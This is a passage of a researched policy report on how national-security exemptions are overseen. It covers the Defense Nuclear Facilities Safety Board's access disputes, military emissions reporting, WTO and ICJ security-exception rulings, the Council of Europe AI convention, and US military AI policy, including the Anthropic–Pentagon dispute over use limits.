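The waste law has its own security exemption. The president may exempt a federal site for a year at a time if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the country. In 1995 President Clinton used this power for a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, after workers alleged that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits. He exempted the base only from disclosing classified information, so federal environmental inspectors could still enter, but the workers never found out what they had breathed. Later presidents have renewed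 the exemption.

### A safety board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, attributes the decision to the waning of the Cold War and to public alarm after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. The board is supposed to have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. About 110 staff cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and inspectors are permanently based at five of those sites.

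The law requires the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The secretary may deny access only to people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their job. This deals with most of the secrecy problem, because cleared experts can read classified files and publish what is safe to release. But the board cannot issue rules, stop work or impose fines. It publishes recommendations, which the secretary must answer in writing but may reject.

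Some of this advice had large effects. After recommendations in 1994 and 1995, the department began to stabilise plutonium that it had left in unsafe forms when production stopped, and adopted a common safety management system across its plants. Other problems the board raised went unresolved for years. In 2012 it warned that a fire in one building at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina could expose more than 1,000 workers to dangerous radiation. Six years later the department had still not resolved the problem to the board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018).

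The National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) concluded that the board's mission was as important as ever but that the board had recently underperformed. Its members did not work well together, and it was sending the department far fewer reports and recommendations than before. By 2025 the board had acted on 36 of the 41 management recommendations that GAO tracked. These reviews mostly cover how well the board ran its office and provide little evidence of how many accidents it prevented, which would be very hard to measure.

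### The dispute over access

In May 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and redefined the "public" whose safety the board protects. People in both parties objected. Scientific American reported that even the board's Republican acting chair, who wanted to cut its staff by a third, thought the order went too far. Congress then amended the law to narrow the secretary's power to refuse access and to confirm that the board may see internal drafts.

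For a few years this seemed to work. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. The department began refusing requests that October. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials instructed field offices not to share draft rules with the board, and to send headquarters any request they thought exceeded the board's authority.

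The officials said that the department is responsible for the safety of its plants and that the board advises rather than regulates, and they cited complaints from field offices that the board's staff asked for more than the law allows. They also noted in the memo that the safety of atomic weapons themselves is outside the board's functions. In its reply, the DNFSB (2026) quoted the next sentence of the statute, which gives it access to any atomic weapons information it needs for its work. The board has the better legal argument, since the law refers to what the board considers necessary, and after 2018 Congress rejected a position much like the officials'.

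In July the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It could not complete a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the board also lacks unredacted reports and schedules of highly hazardous work at the Nevada test site. Security clearances do not guarantee inspectors access, because an agency can refuse them for reasons other than security. Officials did not say in any of the eight denials that classified information might leak. They called the material internal, preliminary or outside the board's remit.

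The board is also in a poor position to insist. It lost its quorum of three in January 2025, and since that October its only member has been Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board loses the power to issue formal recommendations, which the secretary must answer. The U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* (2026), a list from mid-November, shows no nominee for the board before the Armed Services Committee. One cause of the vacancies is the 2020 legislation that strengthened the board's access. It also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire, so a president can now empty the board by not nominating replacements.

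This is happening while the department tries to build more weapons. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, describes a programme called "Project Velocity" that it thinks is meant to weaken safety rules at the plants (*Virtual Briefing*, 2026). The department is also restructuring the citizens' board that advises it on Hanford. It told reporters that the change would broaden opportunities for the local community, while a watchdog group said that the change guts oversight (OPB, *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board*, 2026).

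### Military greenhouse gases

People living near the weapons plants could sue. A military's greenhouse gas emissions have no equivalent group of neighbours, so outsiders depend on governments to report them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted only some military emissions, although people often say it exempted the military altogether. At the Pentagon's urging, American negotiators obtained a decision that kept emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals. Those totals also left out fuel for international flights and voyages, military or civilian. Emissions from bases and training at home still counted, although a government could merge them with civilian figures to keep them confidential. Only developed countries had targets, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

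The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no military exemption, and it requires both developed countries and developing ones, such as China and India, to report their emissions regularly. But governments set their own targets, and the reporting guidelines still let them merge military figures with other emissions and leave multilateral operations and international fuel out of their totals. The United States, whose armed forces probably use more fuel than any other military, left the agreement in January 2026.

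The most widely cited estimate of total military emissions comes from two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory. In 2022 they estimated that the world's militaries produce about 5.5 per cent of global emissions, or 2,750 million tonnes a year, with a range from 3.3 to 7 per cent. They calculated emissions per soldier in the few countries that publish usable data, then scaled up by the size of other countries' forces. An error in the American or European figures therefore carries over into the global estimate.

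Only part of the military's estimated 5.5 per cent share of global emissions is missing from national totals. Bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft produce about 500 million tonnes of the estimate, or 1 per cent of global emissions. Most of the rest comes from supply chains, such as making steel for tanks, and governments that file inventories already count it under industry without labelling it military. The missing emissions are some part of the 500 million tonnes, but the published data are too poor to show how large a part. War adds to the total, and one research group estimated that three years of fighting in Ukraine had caused about 230 million tonnes of emissions, including those from fires and future rebuilding.

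The security argument for hiding these figures is fairly weak. Daily fuel use could reveal preparations for an attack, but an annual total published more than a year late reveals very little. The Pentagon itself told Congress that it emitted 51 million tonnes in 2021, about as much as Sweden.

### Why naval reactors did better

The US Navy has run reactors on ships since 1955, for more than 7,000 reactor-years in all, and says it has never had a reactor accident. Like the weapons plants, its reactor programme writes and enforces its own safety rules. Congress exempted it from the safety board's oversight in 1988. Letting an operator regulate itself is therefore not always disastrous.

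Much of the evidence for this record comes from the Navy itself. Its reactor programme publishes yearly figures on radiation exposure and waste, and the Navy attributes neither of its two nuclear submarine losses, in 1963 and 1968, to a reactor accident. There is also some outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new reactor designs, although its advice isn't binding. In 1991 GAO examined the programme's land sites, with access to classified files, and found their safety practices adequate.

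Other armed forces regulated their own reactors with worse results. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Its design allowed a runaway reaction if someone lifted a single control rod too far by hand. The Soviet navy had several reactor accidents. One, during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985, killed ten people, and the authorities kept it secret for years.

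The American record probably owes most to the authority and job security of the person in charge. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for over thirty years, chose its officers himself, and could hold up a ship that he thought unsafe. His successors serve eight-year terms, answer to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and are hard for an impatient commander to remove. A common explanation is that the crew sleeps a few metres from the reactor, but that can't be enough, because Soviet crews did too. Money and good engineering also helped, and we can't separate these causes by comparing so few programmes.

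Unlike Hanford, the Navy also needed outsiders' trust. Its ships visit foreign ports, and a host government could have barred them all after one serious leak. Hanford supplied its plutonium only to the federal government, which owned the plant.

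## Who decides whether a security claim is valid?

When Department of Energy officials refused the safety board's requests in 2025 and 2026, they decided for themselves that the board had asked for too much, and the board could not overrule them. Trade disputes have produced the fullest arguments between governments over who may judge such claims, because trade restrictions are public and cost exporters money, which gives foreign governments a reason to sue.

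### The words "which it considers necessary"

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, limits tariffs and most discrimination between trading partners. Article XXI is its security exception. Part (a) lets a member withhold information, and part (c) covers duties under the UN Charter. Most disputes concern part (b), which lets a member take "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear material or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

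If "which it considers" applies to the whole clause, the clause is self-judging, and a member can end a case by invoking it. If the phrase applies only to "necessary", an outsider can still check whether there was a war or an emergency.

The United States proposed this text, and its own delegation had disagreed over who should decide whether a security claim is valid. The WTO's *Russia* (2019), the report of the first panel to interpret the clause, recounts the delegation's debate in July 1947. Some delegates wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Others expected foreign governments to abuse such a right, and one thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter", the draft treaty from which the GATT took the clause, than to grant it. The second group won the vote. When a Dutch delegate later asked what an emergency was, an American cited the years before December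 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but already tightly controlled its trade.

### Why governments avoided a ruling

Until 1989 the GATT needed a consensus to appoint a panel, so a government could block a case against itself. Members could vote on a complaint, but that was little help to an isolated state. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against eastern Europe, and it lost by 17 votes to one. In 1985 Nicaragua got a panel to examine an American embargo, but only on terms that barred the panel from judging the American security claim.

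Governments also feared the precedents they might set. In 1951 Congress restricted imports of cheese and other dairy products, citing essential security and an international emergency. The administration did not defend the restrictions under Article XXI. Its under secretary of agriculture told the Senate that doing so would give other countries "a good excuse" to block American farm products. Sweden relied on the article in 1975 when it limited shoe imports, arguing that it would need its own shoemakers in a war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden lifted most of the limits in 1977.

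Such claims were unusual. The WTO panel found that most uses of the emergency clause had concerned armed conflict or acute crises, and inferred that governments had generally been restrained in using it.

### What the panel decided in the Russian case

From January 2016 Russia stopped lorries and trains from Ukraine from crossing the shared border on their way to Kazakhstan. They had to go through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and from July many goods could not cross Russia at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia offered no defence under the ordinary trade rules. It argued that because it had invoked Article XXI, the panel could not examine the matter further. The United States, which had imposed sanctions on Russia over the same conflict, agreed that no panel could review the claim.

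The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three circumstances are meant to limit a member's discretion, which they could not do if the member also decided whether they applied. The panel therefore judged for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise concerns about defence or public order.

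Russia would describe its emergency only through a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a member's border, so the panel relied on UN resolutions that had already recorded the armed conflict in Ukraine. It did not ask who was responsible for the conflict, so a state can apparently rely on an emergency that it helped to create. The panel then compared dates and found that Russia had introduced every restriction during the emergency.

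On the remaining points, the panel gave Russia far more discretion. A member may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and it must describe the security interest clearly enough to show that the claim is genuine. The further the emergency is from war, the more the member has to explain. Russia had explained very little, but the panel found its explanation "minimally satisfactory" because there was an armed conflict in a neighboring country.

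Good faith also requires a plausible link between the measure and the interest. A measure fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that the member could not plausibly have adopted it to protect that interest. Russia's restrictions met this test, so Russia alone could decide whether they were necessary. The panel did not consider whether border inspections would have protected the same interest with less harm to trade.

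Russia thus won the case even though the panel rejected its argument about review. Ukraine had called the restrictions retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU, and the timing supported this, since the first of the 2016 restrictions began on the day the agreement took effect. The panel accepted that the restrictions were a direct response to the agreement, but found that the agreement could not be separated from the wider crisis. The European Court of Human Rights, applying Article 18, would have asked which purpose predominated. The WTO test is much easier for a government with mixed motives to meet, because one plausible security purpose is enough.

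### The Saudi ruling

A government can still fail this test, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020. It had cut all relations with Qatar in June 2017, accusing Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. Two months later, a pirate service called beoutQ began broadcasting programmes from beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi law firms would not represent beIN, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ.

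Qatar sued under the WTO's intellectual property treaty, which has the same security clause. The WTO panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused Saudi Arabia for keeping Qataris out of its courts, since a government that had barred them from its territory might plausibly do this too. But the panel found no plausible link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate, because prosecution would not have required contact with any Qatari and the piracy also harmed football bodies such as FIFA and the Premier League.

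The United Arab Emirates had argued that the panel should judge the break with Qatar as a whole rather than as separate measures. Under that approach, the general emergency might also have excused the piracy.

### American tariffs and labels

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium from most countries, including close allies. It argued that imports were weakening industries it needed for national security. According to *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022), China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained at the WTO, and the same three panelists heard all four cases.

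The United States insisted that Article XXI was self-judging. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, points out that the United States argued there was an emergency only near the end of the case. Its evidence included statements by G7 leaders about global excess steelmaking capacity. The panel in the Chinese case concluded that the evidence did not establish an emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022). The defence failed at that stage, so the panel did not have to assess whether the tariffs were a plausible way to protect security.

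The American concern had some basis, because a country that makes little steel may struggle to build ships and shells in a long war. But that is a lasting weakness, and the clause covers emergencies. The tariffs also appear to have had a commercial purpose. Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, says the Biden administration used them to extract import quotas from trading partners such as the EU.

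Later that month another panel ruled on a United States requirement that goods from Hong Kong be marked "China", introduced after China imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong, but found that relations had not come close enough to breaking down to count as an emergency, since trade and co-operation continued in many areas. This is a stricter standard than the Russian panel's "heightened tension or crisis". WTO panels do not bind one another, so a government cannot be sure which standard a panel will apply to its claim.

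A security claim can help the country that makes it even if the claim fails. The metals panel held that, because the United States had acted under Article XXI, the WTO's separate rules on emergency protection for industries did not apply. Those rules sometimes let other countries retaliate. In August 2023 another panel ruled against China's retaliatory tariffs for much the same reason.

### The American reply

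The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the metals rulings on the day they appeared, saying that the government would not let WTO panels make decisions about American security and would keep the tariffs (USTR 2022). It appealed in January 2023, but the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A panel report has no binding force while an appeal is pending. A law firm's note, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, concluded that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

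A practical argument for the American position is that a government is unlikely to give up a measure it thinks essential because three trade experts disagree, so a ruling may only damage the WTO. In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested that an injured member should instead bring a "non-violation" complaint, in which it accepts that nobody broke a rule but seeks compensation for lost trade benefits. The United States had offered Norway and Switzerland this route, or mediation, after its appeal, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Security of Steel Capacity* (2023).

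This is a reasonable compromise. The state keeps its security measure but provides compensation for it, which would discourage frivolous claims. An American delegate described a similar form of redress in 1947. The Trump administration's March 2026 proposal is less balanced because it would let each member decide whether a measure is necessary and whether an emergency exists, and a panel could only "note the invocation". International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) discusses whether compensation is still on offer.

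The United States says it has held for more than 70 years that each member decides for itself when the security exception applies. That is broadly true of its statements in disputes, but in 1947 its delegation voted against giving each member the power to interpret the exception. *US in the spotlight at WTO meet* (AFP, 2026) reports that other governments resisted the new US proposal because they found the concept of security too vague to justify measures such as extra tariffs. A binding interpretation would need the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's members, and their ministers' 2026 meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended in failure, according to the Centre for European Reform (2026). In 2025 President Trump had ended allies' exemptions from the metal tariffs and then doubled the rate to 50 per cent for most countries.

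### Two cases at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has dealt with security clauses in two treaties whose wording differs by one important verb.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua complained that the United States had mined its harbours, supported armed rebels and imposed a trade embargo. The United States withdrew from the case before the court ruled on these complaints. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The court contrasted this with the GATT, which allows action that a party "considers necessary", and concluded that the treaty left judges to decide what was necessary. It held that mining harbours could not possibly be necessary. It also held that the embargo was not necessary, because the United States had criticised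 the same Nicaraguan policies for four years and nothing showed how they had become a threat to its essential security in May 1985, when it imposed the embargo.

The treaty at issue in *Djibouti v. France* (2008) let a state refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its security or other essential interests. Djibouti wanted the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The court said that France had very wide discretion but had to act in good faith, and it accepted the refusal. However, it held that France had breached the treaty's requirement to give reasons, because it had not given them to Djibouti.

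The American embargo would probably have been easier to defend under the French treaty's wording. The mining would still have been hard to defend, because a state has to judge its security interests in good faith.

### Does review change what governments do?

The record of compliance at the WTO is poor. Members have adopted only one of the rulings on the security exception, and it required no change from Russia, which had won. The United States ignored the Nicaragua judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It lifted the embargo only in 1990, after Nicaraguan voters had chosen a new government. France had little to comply with, because the court treated its finding as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to hand over the file.

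Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report in July 2020, although no judges were available to hear the appeal (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). Yet within weeks its intellectual property authority agreed with the television regulator to enforce intellectual property rights jointly (World IP Review, *Saudi Arabia breached TRIPS over beoutQ, rules WTO*). The ruling may have contributed, but the Saudi sovereign wealth fund was also trying to buy the English football club Newcastle United, and the piracy had angered the Premier League. The purchase went through in October 2021, as Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on beIN.

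In 2005 an arbitration tribunal rejected Argentina's claim that a security clause in an investment treaty excused it from compensating CMS, an American gas investor, for measures taken during the country's economic crisis. Argentina settled only in 2013, paying a discounted amount after the United States had withdrawn trade preferences. National judges and legislatures have often acted faster. Britain, for instance, replaced its detention power within months of the House of Lords ruling.

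These cases suggest that a losing government changes course when refusing to comply would harm its interests or when its own institutions act on the ruling. They do not show how often governments avoided making weak claims because they expected someone to test them. The American cheese restrictions suggest that the fear of being copied by other governments can also restrain a government, even without a tribunal.

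### The test applied to the AI convention

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a party does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The article does not include the words "considers" or "necessary".

| Clause | What a reviewer examines | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| US–Nicaragua treaty: measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests | Whether the measure was necessary | Nothing conclusively |
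| GATT, Article XXI(b)(iii): action the state "considers necessary" in an emergency | Emergency, timing, good faith and a plausible link | Necessity and, within limits, its own interests |
| France–Djibouti treaty: refusal if the state "considers" that helping is likely to harm its security | Good faith, and whether the state gave reasons | Whether harm is likely |
| AI convention, Article 3(2): activities "related to" protecting national security interests | Probably whether the activity really relates to security | Probably its own interests, within limits |

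Because the clause omits the word "considers", it is probably not self-judging. The drafting history supports this reading, since the December 2023 draft included a self-judging option that the negotiators did not adopt. WTO judges have read the similar phrase "relating to" as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A reviewer of the AI convention would not have to follow them, and a government could argue that "related to" requires only a loose connection.

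Suppose the intelligence agency in the earlier example says it scanned the rally for a bomber. A reviewer could ask what interest the agency was protecting, whether the scan served that interest, and whether officers also searched for journalists. If they did, the convention would arguably apply to those searches. A welfare office could not exempt itself from the convention simply by calling benefit fraud a threat to the state.

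But the reviewer could not reject the exemption on the grounds that cameras at one railway station would have been enough, or that the agency had never tested its software. The clause does not require the activity to be necessary, or even the interest to be "essential", a word that the Russian panel thought narrowed the GATT exception. Questions of necessity would arise only under the human rights law that the clause mentions. The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) leaves even less to examine, because the convention imposes no further requirements once a reviewer has decided that something is a defence matter.

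It is also unclear who would review a claim. The convention leaves states to settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, including the convention's own conference of member states. Some national courts may be able to apply the convention, but the European Court of Human Rights enforces a different treaty. A reviewer of a secret scanning programme would also depend on whatever evidence the agency agreed to show, whereas the panel in the Russian case could use UN resolutions because the war was public.

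## How is exempt military and intelligence AI overseen today?

A military or intelligence agency that is exempt from the AI Act or the Council of Europe convention still has rules to follow. The law of armed conflict governs its attacks, its ministry issues directives, and inspectors and legislators can ask what it has done. The United States is the most useful case because it publishes more of its military AI policy than most countries and changed much of that policy in 2026.

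### The general rules

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack no matter what software helped plan it. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These rules don't specify how to test software, which records to keep, or what error rate is tolerable. However, an officer who relied on an untested tool might well breach the duty to take precautions.

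Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would violate international law. The United States has not joined the treaty but conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. Government lawyers conduct the reviews and rarely publish them. They ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, which is a much easier test to pass than whether troops will use it lawfully. Software that only suggests targets may not count as a weapon.

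The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who audits programmes and can read classified files. But the defence secretary may stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, and must then give Congress the reasons. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

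### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule specific to military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. According to FAS, a policy research group, it aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

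The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the directive literally required that, no procedure would be needed to approve weapons that choose their own targets. "Appropriate" judgment can mean that an officer decides where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

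Outsiders also can't see how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. A law passed later in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive, and another requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notice of waivers and adds legal reviews to the reports. Legislators may therefore know a good deal that the public does not.

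The directive's definition was written for weapons, but much military AI is software that helps people find and rank targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Unless some change like these is made, a tool could greatly influence whom an army attacks and never go through the review.

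### From the 2024 framework to NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security that covered the national security systems civilian AI rules leave out. An accompanying public framework set out what agencies could not do and what they had to check first.

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also listed "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data so that police or soldiers could act on the match. For those, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, monitor it and keep an annual inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices if they would seriously impede critical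 operations.

If an American agency had scanned the rally in the earlier example, it would probably have had to test the software and list the system, but it would not have had to show the results to anyone outside the executive branch. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by an analyst at the Brennan Center, calls the framework an important step forward but faults it for giving agencies discretion and relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

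On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance" and accuses earlier administrations of slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A detailed list | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
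| Riskier uses | A "high-impact" list with minimum checks | No list; a later policy is to set the rules |
| Inventory | Annual, for high-impact uses | None specified; the later policy is to cover reporting |
| Testing of new models | A civilian institute leads voluntary unclassified tests | National security agencies develop their own methods and a test range |
| Responsibility | Agency heads and chief AI officers | Commanders and agency heads, through the chain of command |
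| Suppliers | No rule against disabling a system | No power to disable or materially change a system without government approval |
| Secret part | Classified annex | Classified annex, due within 90 days |

NSPM-11 relies heavily on the chain of command, making commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. This has the clear advantage that an officer can't blame the software. But the chain of command also needs to be checked itself. If a general wants results quickly and a captain doubts the targeting tool, the captain must complain to someone who works for the general.

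The classified annex has a precedent in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which also had one, partly about countering hostile uses of AI. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a list of the tests a system failed would help an enemy defeat it. The difference is that the 2024 framework's main limits on American agencies were public, so outsiders could at least compare them with what came to light about the agencies' conduct.

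The memorandum's toughest language concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year. Its head must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but no one has to report it to Congress.

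Supporters see a reasonable balance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption and clear accountability as parts of one policy. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomes the plans to update policy and hire technical staff. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads it as an attempt by a government that buys its most advanced AI from companies to develop its own ways of testing that AI. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities under Biden, finds more continuity than change but questions whether this White House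 will respect the checks that the policy depends on.

Critics focus on what the new memorandum removed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, points out that the memorandum instructs agencies to respect civil liberties without specifying how. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although noncitizens in the country also have constitutional rights. Horowitz is right that the stated principles overlap, but EPIC has the stronger argument on enforceable detail. An inspector could check whether an agency had filed an inventory much more easily than whether it had kept its AI "consistent with" the Constitution.

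Much therefore depends on two documents that were due by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and officials had the same deadline for a governance policy on AI in national security systems. That policy should follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it could restore much of what the 2024 framework required.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the revised directive, though it may have done so without publishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's drone plans in detail as of 2 December but does not mention a revised directive. It is also unconfirmed whether the governance policy or the annex met the deadline. NSPM-11 cancelled the old guidance immediately and left the replacement for later, so agencies had at least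 three months without specific public rules of this kind.

The short deadline worried some legislators from the start. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire under the new directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter, Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", and that an accident could cost American forces access to bases abroad. These military reasons for caution don't depend on any concern for civil liberties. Horowitz, however, thinks that an update made sense because the technology had changed, and that its merits depend on what it contains.

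### Can a supplier act as a check?

A company that builds an AI model knows the model's weaknesses and can write limits on its use into a contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold the Pentagon to two such limits, and the outcome is the best available evidence of how much a supplier can restrict military use.

Anthropic's Claude was running on the military's classified systems under a contract that barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm. These included designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts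 a company out of defence work.

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which its chief executive later called "rushed", according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. By May the department had deals with eight companies for its classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* notes that the clause covers "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, while agencies usually describe what they collect on Americans as incidental. It gives the example of location data that a military command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of those users were Americans, the purchase would have covered nearly a million Americans, and the agencies would regard that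 collection as unintentional.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the contract needed no extra limits because the law and the department's policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans. There is a good argument of principle for this position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during a battle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On that reading, a limit to lawful uses is weak because the law has not caught up with AI. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the talks collapsed over this kind of bulk commercial data.

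The government had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

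The appeals ruling matters for other companies too, because a supplier would enforce a limit through its ability to influence the model. If a court treats that ability as a danger in itself, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with uncooperative suppliers, few companies will insist on limits that the Pentagon dislikes. The California ruling gives suppliers some protection, but mainly for what they say.

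Suppliers would be an uneven check even if the courts protected them fully, because each company sets its own limits and the public has no say in them. *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, by the anti-surveillance group Restore the Fourth, quotes a report that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on intercepts collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The group objects that these intercepts include many Americans' messages. Competition also weakens suppliers' limits, as the OpenAI deal showed within hours.

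### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

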